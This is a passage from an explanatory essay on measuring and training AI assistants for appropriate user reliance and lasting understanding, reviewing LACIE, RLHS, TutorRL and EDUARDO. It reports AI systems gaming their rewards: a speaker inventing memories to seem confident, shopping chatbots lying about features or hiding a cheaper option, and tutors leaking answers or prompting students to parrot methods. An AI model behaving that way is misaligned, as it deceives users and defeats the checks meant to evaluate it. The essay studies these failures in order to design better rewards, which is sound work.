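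Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) behaved more like Ana than Ben. They received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Some also saw separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, an explanation, or both. Participants who saw only the overall advice responded appropriately, by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 61.8% of trials. With both additions, this rose to 66.9%, but only because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at recognising its mistakes. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, more than any group did. Across the whole study, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they accepted about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice.

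Acceptance also means little when the user already agreed with the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as a probability that applies only to disagreements:

γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ ],

where *y*ᴴ is the person's own answer, *y*ᴬᴵ is the AI's and *a* is the final choice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates this rate separately for right and wrong advice, using the answers people gave before they saw the AI's. An ordinary chat contains no such record, so a developer would have to ask users for their own answer first.

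The four outcomes also differ in how much they matter. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and rejecting the answer changes nothing. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it is worthwhile only when *p* − 4(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must exceed 80%. If acting on a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold is 50%. A user could therefore sensibly accept an answer about a film that is 70% likely to be right and reject an equally likely one about mixing medicines. If the answer about medicines turns out to be right, her caution counts as a mistake in a simple tally of the four outcomes.

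### Training on a listener's reaction

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) turned the four outcomes into training data using two language models. A speaker model answers trivia questions and conveys how sure it is through a percentage, a phrase such as "I'd guess", or its tone. A listener model then decides whether to accept the answer.

For each of 10,000 questions, the speaker wrote ten answers, and the listener gave its probability of accepting each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew about the subject, but it still tended to accept answers that it would have given itself. They therefore deleted the answer from the text, so that the listener had to judge by how the rest of it sounded. They counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability was above the median, and ranked the outcomes as follows:

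right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted.

They used this ranking to build 13,785 pairs of better and worse answers. They then trained the speaker on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one and doesn't need a separate reward model.

In the human study, five people judged the original and trained models' answers to 100 questions. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game, and excluded questions whose answers the judges already knew. That left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The last row below is calculated by subtraction.

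| Outcome | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

The judges accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones as before. Overall acceptance fell from 80% to 60%, so a developer who tracked only that figure might have thought the training had made the model worse.

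These judges were unusually well prepared to use the signal. To qualify, they had to respond as expected to examples that were clearly confident or clearly unsure, and they were told that wrongly rejecting an answer was better than wrongly accepting one. Like the results from Band and colleagues' selected readers, these results are weaker evidence about users who skim an answer or want it to be true.

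The trained model also declined to answer about 25% of questions in the automated test, compared with under 1% before training. The original model had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained model declined, and on 62% of the others. The trained model was therefore fairly good at choosing which questions to decline, but users lost some right answers. When it answered, it was about as accurate as before, so the training mainly changed how it expressed its knowledge.

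The ranking may have contributed to this, because it puts a doubtful-sounding wrong answer above a doubtful-sounding right one. One of the five kinds of training pair trained the model to prefer this order. The order makes sense as a judgement of the listener's reaction, since a listener should reject a wrong answer, but the user would be better off with the right answer, even a hesitant one.

LACIE also doesn't penalise false reasons for confidence. Before and after training, the speaker sometimes supported an answer with an invented memory, such as having learned about an event at school. If the memory persuades the listener to accept a correct answer, training still rewards the speaker.

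### Do people notice that an assistant is always wrong?

LACIE's listener judges each answer separately, but real users return to the same assistant and could learn from its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people do. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

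The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In experiments 1 and 2, this conversation was about a question they were unsure of, and the adviser was right about half the time. In experiment 3, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. Some participants in experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer.

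| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

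Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the 10-point difference in experiment 3 could be due to chance. An adviser's record mattered much more when students got feedback. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times and might have drawn different kinds of students, but the pattern was the same in experiment 3, which assigned feedback at random.

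Even with feedback, 61% of participants in experiment 1 followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times. This is partly because they were unsure, as the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In experiment 3, where participants were confident, that estimate was only about 3%. Without feedback, 48% of them followed the always-wrong adviser, which was clearly above chance, but with feedback 21% did, which was not clearly above it.

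People could partly resist false claims when they already felt sure of the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that arguing for the truth made an AI adviser about 17 points more successful against people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point more successful against people who were 50% confident. That is little protection for someone who asks an assistant because she doesn't know the answer. Participants who resisted a false claim became warier of the adviser in the final conversation only if they had received feedback.

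Asking users whether they trust an assistant doesn't reveal how they will behave. In experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet most still took its advice. In experiment 2, participants noticed that the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes than the others but did not rely on it more.

A fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and all participants received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Trust in AI seems to start high and fall when people see it make mistakes, which is a problem where people rarely see its mistakes.

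The advisers in these studies had instructions to persuade and could lie, so conditions were harsher than in normal use. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and all five conversations took place in one session. People with money or health at stake might check more carefully, but they would rarely get feedback as quick and clear as the experimenters provided.

### Rating advice after the outcome

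The people who rate assistants usually lack that feedback too. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Machine Bullshit*, proposes showing raters the outcome of the assistant's advice before they rate it. In this method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the outcome to avoid the cost and harm of letting real people act on bad advice.

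The method depends on a difference between two ways of valuing a conversation. Foresight value is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what she believes after the chat. Hindsight value, in the form used for training, is how well the simulator expects them to turn out. In simplified notation,

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) · *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*).

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *U*(*s*) is how well the user's choice serves her in that state, *b*(*s*) is the probability she gives to that state, and *P*(*s*) is the probability the simulator gives to it. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making her more optimistic, which changes *b* but not *P*, because the simulator does not take the conversation as input. A rating given straight after a chat reflects foresight value, as did the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that probably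 helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

The main test was a simulated online shop. Each shopper wanted one product, such as a television, and had a feature it must include. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of three options, but the shopper had to ask about the features and sometimes the prices too. She then bought one option or nothing. The researchers scored her choice as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
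- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid.

Take a buyer who needs an 8K television, which is one with a very high screen resolution.

| Choice | Has 8K? | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Yes | $900 | 900 / 900 = 1 |
| Set B | Yes | $1,200 | 900 / 1,200 = 0.75 |
| Set C | No | $700 | −1 |
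| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

If the chatbot convinces her that set C is 95% likely to have 8K, she expects it to be a bargain. Even if we ignore the extra saving and count a suitable purchase as 1 and an unsuitable one as −1, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a simulator gives set C only a 5% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. Training on her first impression therefore rewards the lie about set C, while training on the outcome penalises it.

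During training, a larger language model played the shopper, visited two shops and chose the one whose chatbot had served it better. For ordinary feedback, it chose immediately after the conversations. In the main version of RLHS, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. With one common training method, the model trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for utility. The model trained with partial hindsight averaged 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for utility. A developer comparing satisfaction scores would have chosen the first model, which left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

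The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people, who each worked through one of ten shopping scenarios using replies the models had written in advance.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
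| Regret (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The differences after that were large and very unlikely to be due to chance. However, participants were not spending their own money, and the outcome was a single clear fact, the same kind the simulated shopper learned during training. Advice about a career or a marriage rarely has an outcome that fits in one message.

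Partial hindsight also left an incentive to hide alternatives. In one example, a buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her the $950 model was the only suitable option, and she bought it. Her utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but she would have had no reason to complain, because her dishwasher did have adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this training may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices. Showing the evaluator the other products too would remove this incentive, but outside a simulated shop nobody has a complete list of the options a user never heard about.

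### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even when a simulated outcome is false, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts, because the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the user.

The argument works for random errors. If the simulator is wrong 20% of the time about whether a product is suitable, a suitable product at the lowest price gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and an unsuitable one gets −0.6. The errors shrink the difference but do not reverse it, so lying to sell an unsuitable product still lowers the reward.

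The argument is weaker for systematic errors. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats every television from a famous brand, including set C, as having 8K. The simulator does not have access to the conversation, but the conversation determines which set the buyer chooses, and therefore which of the simulator's errors affects the reward. If a chatbot falsely says set C has 8K, she buys it, and the simulator reports a suitable set for $700. An honest chatbot leads her to buy set A, which is also suitable but costs $900. The dishonest chatbot gets at least as much reward as the honest one, and more if the evaluator considers the price. To rule this out, the simulator's errors would have to be independent of the user's choice as well as the chatbot's words.

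Words can also affect the reward more directly. The evaluator remembers the conversation as well as seeing the outcome, so a charming chatbot could still earn a better rating for the same purchase.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference small enough to be noise, and was still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This shows that the method can tolerate some inaccuracy. But the experiment didn't test errors that consistently favour certain products, and a simulator has few chances to make such errors in a shop whose products have listed features.

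Errors may also grow during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed ways to train language models and another predicted how well each proposal would work. The researchers ran some of the proposals to check the predictions. A fixed predictor was at first about as reliable as one they kept updating, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed. Similarly, a shopping chatbot could learn to recommend things its simulator had never assessed.

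Updating the simulator on preferences can make its predictions less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted the outcomes of actions such as pushing an object, and estimated the chance of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the standard formula for training reward models, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred. The model learned from preferences about its predictions, not about advice to users, so the result doesn't show that RLHS would fail in this way. But it is a reason to check a simulator against real outcomes even when the judge is truthful.

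Real users sometimes provide hindsight in their next message. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows a model that message and recalculates how likely each word of its earlier reply would have been. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting a paragraph, the paragraph's words become less likely, and training discourages them. This method needs no simulator, but it captures only what users notice during the chat. The buyer of set C, for example, will discover her mistake when the television arrives and may never tell the chatbot.

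### What a good outcome leaves out

Even real outcomes are an imperfect guide to the quality of advice, because luck affects them. Suppose one shop's recommendations are suitable 60% of the time and another's 50%, and a buyer tries one product from each. In 30% of cases only the better shop's product is suitable, and in 20% only the worse shop's is. The worse shop therefore wins 40% of the comparisons that distinguish the two. More comparisons average out this luck, but they do not reveal overconfidence that leaves the purchase unchanged. If a chatbot says a TV "definitely" has 8K when the chance is 60%, and an honest answer would have led to the same purchase, both answers earn the same reward, although the first leaves the buyer overconfident.

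Some harms also come too late to count. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees *N* steps into the future, the resulting error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(*N*+1) · (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ),

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and γ is the discount that makes each step count slightly less than the one before. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, the part that the evaluator cannot see is 73% of the maximum possible difference after 30 days, and 2.5% after a year. The second figure looks reassuring, but only because this discount makes anything that happens in ten years count for practically nothing. For the woman with high blood pressure, a stroke in ten years may be the outcome that matters most.

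A good choice can also come from obedience. If the chatbot says "buy set A" and gives no reason, a buyer who complies scores 1, the same as one who has learned how to compare televisions. A good choice may be all she wants from a shopping assistant. But rewarding only the choice can discourage an assistant from helping users check its advice. Suppose that accepting right advice scores 1, accepting wrong advice scores −1 and rejecting advice scores 0. One user always obeys, while another checks the advice, catching 60% of wrong answers but also rejecting 5% of right ones.

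| Share of advice that is right | Always obeys | Checks the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If the developer trains the assistant on questions it answers correctly 95% of the time, the reward slightly favours getting users to follow its answers without checking them. When users later ask harder questions, which it answers correctly only 80% of the time, those who learned to follow its answers do worse than those who learned to check them.

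## Understanding that carries over to new problems

An assistant meant to produce understanding should help users handle new problems on their own. A buyer who has learned to compare televisions can judge an unfamiliar model, while one who only follows the advice to buy set A needs advice again at the next purchase. Most attempts to turn this goal into a training reward concern tutors for school mathematics, where right answers are easy to check and new problems are easy to write.

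### Reciting a proof

Suppose a student can recite the standard proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. Assume that √2 = *a*/*b*, with the fraction in lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even, and so *a* is even. Writing *a* as 2*c* gives *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even as well. But then the fraction was not in lowest terms, which contradicts the assumption.

The student believes every line of the proof, and every line is true, so she does perfectly on any test of whether her beliefs about the proof are true. But she may not see that the same proof works for √3 if she replaces "even" with "divisible by 3". With √4 she may do worse, replacing each 2 with a 4 and "proving" that √4 is irrational, although it equals 2. The step from "*a*² is divisible by 4" to "*a* is divisible by 4" fails, since 2² is divisible by 4 and 2 is not.

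The philosopher Alison Hills uses this kind of failure to separate understanding from knowledge. In her example, which Grimm discusses in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong, and that the reason is the suffering of animals under modern farming methods. If both claims are true, he knows the conclusion and the reason for it. But he may still have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions, and Hills concludes that he doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. In a similar case from Pritchard, a child whose house burned down learns from a fire chief that faulty wiring caused the fire, but has no idea how wiring could start one.

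Catherine Elgin takes the separation further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), she argued that we cannot make sense of the greatest achievements of science and art if we see them as aiming only at knowledge. She also holds that something short of knowledge can be enough for understanding. For instance, a picture of blood vessels as stiff pipes is not strictly true, but it could help the woman with high blood pressure predict the effect of a drug that widens blood vessels. If Elgin is right, an assistant that aimed only to give users true beliefs would sometimes reject the most helpful explanation.

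Other philosophers think that understanding is just knowledge. Peter Lipton wrote that it takes "simply more knowledge", namely knowledge of causes. His view can be extended to proofs if we replace causes with reasons. The student who recites the proof does not know that the step from *a*² to *a* works because 2 is prime. If we tell her, she can recite one more true sentence, but when she meets √6 she may decide that the proof fails because 6 is not prime. It still works, because a square divisible by both 2 and 3 has a root divisible by both. We could keep telling her more facts, and each might leave her just as helpless with the next number.

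Grimm treats understanding as a kind of knowledge but rejects the idea that it consists in accepting sentences. A person can learn from someone else that 207 + 86 = 293, and even that this is necessarily true, without seeing why the sum has to be 293. Similarly, a person can know what caused something without grasping how the effect depends on the cause, and for Grimm only that grasp amounts to understanding. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024) lists it among the most debated questions in the field.

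A developer mostly doesn't need to settle whether a student who lacks understanding is missing a special ability or a large stock of further knowledge. In either case, a question about √6 will reveal the gap, while asking the student to repeat the proof that √2 is irrational will not. Both sides therefore have grounds to accept a transfer test, which sets a new problem that needs the same idea. It is harder to say how different the new problem should be. A student who has only learned to swap 2 for 3 in the proof will pass on √3 but fail on √4, which is rational.

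### Feeling that one understands

Asking users whether they understand is an unreliable way to measure understanding, though it would be much easier than testing them on new problems. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that people can be wrong about whether they understand something, and psychologists have found that they often are.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.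 When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers estimated the drop at about half a standard deviation. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

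People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely explanation is that they mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. For example, someone who can use a zipper may think they understand its mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they can quickly get from a search engine or an AI. If so, an assistant could strengthen the feeling of understanding just by being available.

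*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Two of the experiments had a control group that explained nothing, so the effect isn't just people giving lower ratings the second time. People seem to come away from a failed explanation feeling generally less knowledgeable, which complicates the usual account that trying to explain a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers.

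This makes self-rated understanding a bad proxy for actual understanding. Asking students to explain an idea back often helps them learn, but it is also what Rozenblit and Keil did to lower people's ratings of their own understanding. A developer who rewarded high ratings would therefore train a tutor to stop asking and give smooth explanations instead.

### The same problem, a new problem and a hidden tutor

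So the student has to solve something, but the reward still depends on which problem she gets and what she can see while she works on it. In one of the problems used to test EDUARDO, a tutor discussed below, the student must find *m*² − 2*m* + 1, given that *m*² − 2*m* − 7 = 0. She doesn't need to solve for *m*, because *m*² − 2*m* is 7, so the answer is 8. In the matching new problem, she must find *r*² − 5*r* + 10, given that *r*² − 5*r* − 4 = 0, and the answer is 14.

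| Test after the conversation | Cheapest way for a tutor to raise the score |
|---|---|
| Same problem, conversation in view | Say "the answer is 8" |
| New variant, conversation in view | Write out the method, for the student to copy with new numbers |
| New variant, tutor's words hidden | Get the student to write the method in her own messages |

The first test rewards a tutor for giving the answer. The second doesn't reward giving the number 8, but it still rewards a complete worked solution, even if the student doesn't understand it. The third takes away any worked solution before the student is tested, so only what she wrote herself can help her.

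That last test also has a loophole, since a tutor can state the method and tell the student to repeat it. The method then appears in her message even though the tutor did the thinking.

### TutorRL and the price of telling

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) used the first of these tests in a method now known as TutorRL. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout training. Each conversation lasted at most 16 turns and covered a problem that the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. The student then tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation in front of it. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, *r*_sol.

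Because this rewards telling, the researchers added a penalty. Other models judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had taught helpfully. If any judgement was negative, the tutor lost λ points:

reward = *r*_sol − λ · (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0).

Suppose telling gives a solve rate of 0.9 and patient teaching gives 0.6. With a penalty λ of 0.2 on telling, telling scores 0.7, higher than teaching, but with λ at 0.5 its score falls to 0.4, which is lower. On a harder problem where teaching reaches only 0.3, telling scores higher even with λ at 0.5, so the right penalty depends on the problem.

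The results below come from 500 problems held out from training, with a judge from a different model family.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without the penalty produced a tutor that gave away nine in ten solutions and had the best score of the five. Some of its hints were fragments of the answer posed as questions, such as "2 + 3 = ?". The penalty clearly works, but less consistently than these rows suggest, since a tutor trained at λ = 1 leaked more than the one trained at 0.75.

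It is hard to tell how much learning any of these rises represents, because a student model counts as correct whether it has followed an argument or just read the answer off the page. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test of transfer, and that they had not validated the method with real students.

### EDUARDO's masked test

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from a term in research on learning for the tutor's basic difficulty: too little help leaves students stuck, and too much leaves them nothing to do. Its method, EDUARDO, uses the same frozen student model as TutorRL but changes the test, giving the model a new variant of the problem and hiding the tutor's words.

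The researchers started from a set of mathematics problems and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, rewrite each with new numbers or a new story while keeping the structure of the solution. To catch faulty rewrites, they had the same model solve each variant without seeing the intended answer and kept only those where the two answers matched, which left 8,671 pairs.

Training on one pair goes as follows.

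1. The student model tries the variant 16 times without any tutoring. This pre-test happens before any conversation exists, so a tutor cannot improve its score by making the student look worse at the start.
2. The tutor and the student model discuss the original problem, for up to 22 turns. The tutor does not receive the solution and has to work it out.
3. A program replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages in place.
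4. The student model reads this masked transcript and tries the variant another 16 times, which is the post-test.

The student model gets no instruction to act confused, so its mistakes are ones it really makes. The reward starts from the normalised gain, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre), if post is higher than pre;

gain = post − pre, otherwise.

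If the student model solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 after it, its share of correct attempts rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, because the share rose by half of the most it could have risen. Going from 12 correct attempts to 14 would also give a gain of 0.5, for the same reason. Dropping from 4 correct attempts to 2 gives −0.125, because decreases are not rescaled.

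Long turns reduce a positive gain. The discount grows quickly above a budget of 150 visible tokens per turn, and a tutor whose turns all ran to 300 tokens would keep only half of the gain. The tutor's private reasoning has a separate budget.

### The two gates

A conversation gets credit for the student model's gain only if it passes two yes-or-no conditions, called gates. If it fails either one, it scores −0.2. A language model judges each gate three times, and the majority decides.

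The first gate is factual correctness. A conversation fails if the tutor says something false, rejects a correct step, or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. The gate also covers some behaviour that has little to do with facts, such as asking the student to repeat what the tutor has just supplied. Macina and colleagues had seen tutors do this during development, and the rule closes that loophole in the masked test.

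The second gate prohibits the tutor from handing over the solution. The tutor may not state the answer before the student does, name the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lay out the whole path and leave only the arithmetic. Hints phrased as questions are held to the same rule, so "What do you get when you factor out *x*?" fails if factoring out *x* was the step the student needed to find. The tutor may still ask guiding questions, name a method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate the idea on a different example.

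The masked test already makes the tutor's explanations useless at the post-test, so the second gate might be redundant. To check, the researchers trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, one with the full method and three that each lacked one component. The last column shows how often an independent scoring model preferred the tutor's next message to the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a recorded conversation.

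| Version | Gain on new variant | Conversations with handover | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new variant | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, while the gain fell by 0.02, well within the margin of error. The 13% in the third row is misleading because more than a quarter of that tutor's turns reached the student model empty, so they could not reveal the solution.

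The gain barely moved because the student model does about equally well on the variant whether it builds the solution or copies it. In both cases, its gain levels off at around 0.24. Much of the gain does not depend on good teaching. Even tutors that gave the student model the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14, which the researchers attribute largely to the student model's own attempts.

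Training then does nothing about handover, because it reinforces only behaviour that scores above average. If conversations with and without handover both average 0.24, training favours neither kind, and a tutor that began with a habit of telling keeps it. The gates changed this by penalising handover. Since telling no longer raised the gain, the researchers didn't have to balance the penalty against the gain for each model, and one setting worked for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

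The gates did not eliminate handover, which still occurred in 31% of the small tutor's conversations, compared with 5% to 7% for two of Google's large general models. The rate was only 9% for the 27-billion-parameter version, but it was also 9% for the model that version started from. The comparison between versions rests on one training run of each, at one size, so the exact contribution of each component is uncertain. Noise in the test problems is unlikely to explain a doubling of handover at nearly the same gain, but another training run could give a different figure.

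Testing on a new variant did show progress that testing only on the original problem would have mostly missed. When the researchers gave the masked test on both, training raised the 27-billion-parameter tutor's gain from 0.22 to 0.29 on the variant, but only from 0.44 to 0.46 on the original.

### What the tutor stopped doing

The reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's behaviour give some idea of what the test encouraged. The researchers had a model classify the moves the 27-billion-parameter tutor made before and after training.

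| Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |

The first two declined because the gates penalize them. The gates alone don't explain the rise in requests for justification, since hints and analogies would have passed them too. A student who justifies a step writes down reasoning that remains when the tutor's words are gone.

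Setting independent work, by contrast, fell to 0.0%. Teachers set independent work as a student improves, giving less help on the second problem than on the first, and by the fourth they may only look at the result. The benefit comes later, when the student has practised deciding what to do without a prompt. But each training conversation covers one problem and ends with a test, so there is no later problem on which that practice could help. Telling the student model to work alone also uses up a turn in which a guiding question might have drawn out a useful line. Macina and colleagues give this explanation, and it seems right to me, although none of their comparisons tested it with longer conversations.

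A tutor that never steps back could matter a good deal for abilities that are supposed to outlast the lessons.

### Simulated students and real ones

All of EDUARDO's evidence comes from simulated students, recorded conversations and model judges, so it doesn't show whether people learn from the tutor. On recorded lessons from one collection, the scoring model rated the 27-billion-parameter tutor's next message above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. On a second collection, the rate fell from 84% to 82%. In simulated lessons with a different student model, the trained tutor was the best of five at giving well-judged support when all had a plain prompt. When the prompt included the grading criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models overtook it on pressing students to reason rigorously.

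The simulated student also differs from a person in that it has no memory apart from the text in front of it, so what it "learned" in the masked test is whatever useful material its own messages contain. A child can remember something the teacher said, which the mask rules out for the student model. She can also forget what she wrote herself, while the student model can reread its own messages during the test. The test is also closer to asking about √3 than about √4, because each variant keeps the structure of the original solution.

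Trials with real students have tested other tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. The trial added LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, to the chat tutoring on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Students who had LearnLM's support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. Solving a problem on a later topic requires more than solving the same problem with new numbers. The trial was small and exploratory, so it is safer to conclude only that LearnLM's students did at least as well as the others, which is how the researchers describe the results overall.

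*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. The AI tutors decided what to teach, working from two fairly simple prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for live teaching. After adjusting for pre-test scores, the researchers found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Including students with no tutor was sensible, because comparing two kinds of tutor cannot by itself show that either one helped.

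These trials make it credible that AI tutors can teach people things they can use on new problems. They provide little evidence about which reward to train a tutor on, since neither compared tutors that differed only in their reward. Simulated gains may also mislead. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran two versions of LearnLM through their test, the student model's solve rate rose by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, the two smallest rises of any tutor they tried. They suggested that LearnLM might be too reluctant to give direct help. A developer choosing a tutor by that simulated score would have ranked LearnLM last, yet the British students who used it did fine. This is only a hint, because the versions, problems and students all differed.

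## Abilities that last without the assistant

A student who solves a new problem at the end of a lesson may be unable to solve it a month later. A developer who wants an assistant to build lasting abilities has to compare what a user can later do alone with what that user could have done after learning another way. Three quantities are easy to confuse: performance with the assistant, unaided performance soon after using it, and unaided performance weeks later.

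Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that companies see the first of these in millions of conversations and almost never see the other two. The first can also rise while the others fall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on an online mathematics platform. According to Fan's summary, once ChatGPT was available, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests.

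### The month-long misinformation study

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested people at the start, middle and end of four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that looked up evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

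Discussing the items raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this decline came from fake items, which participants increasingly mistook for real ones. The abstract gives both figures as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points.

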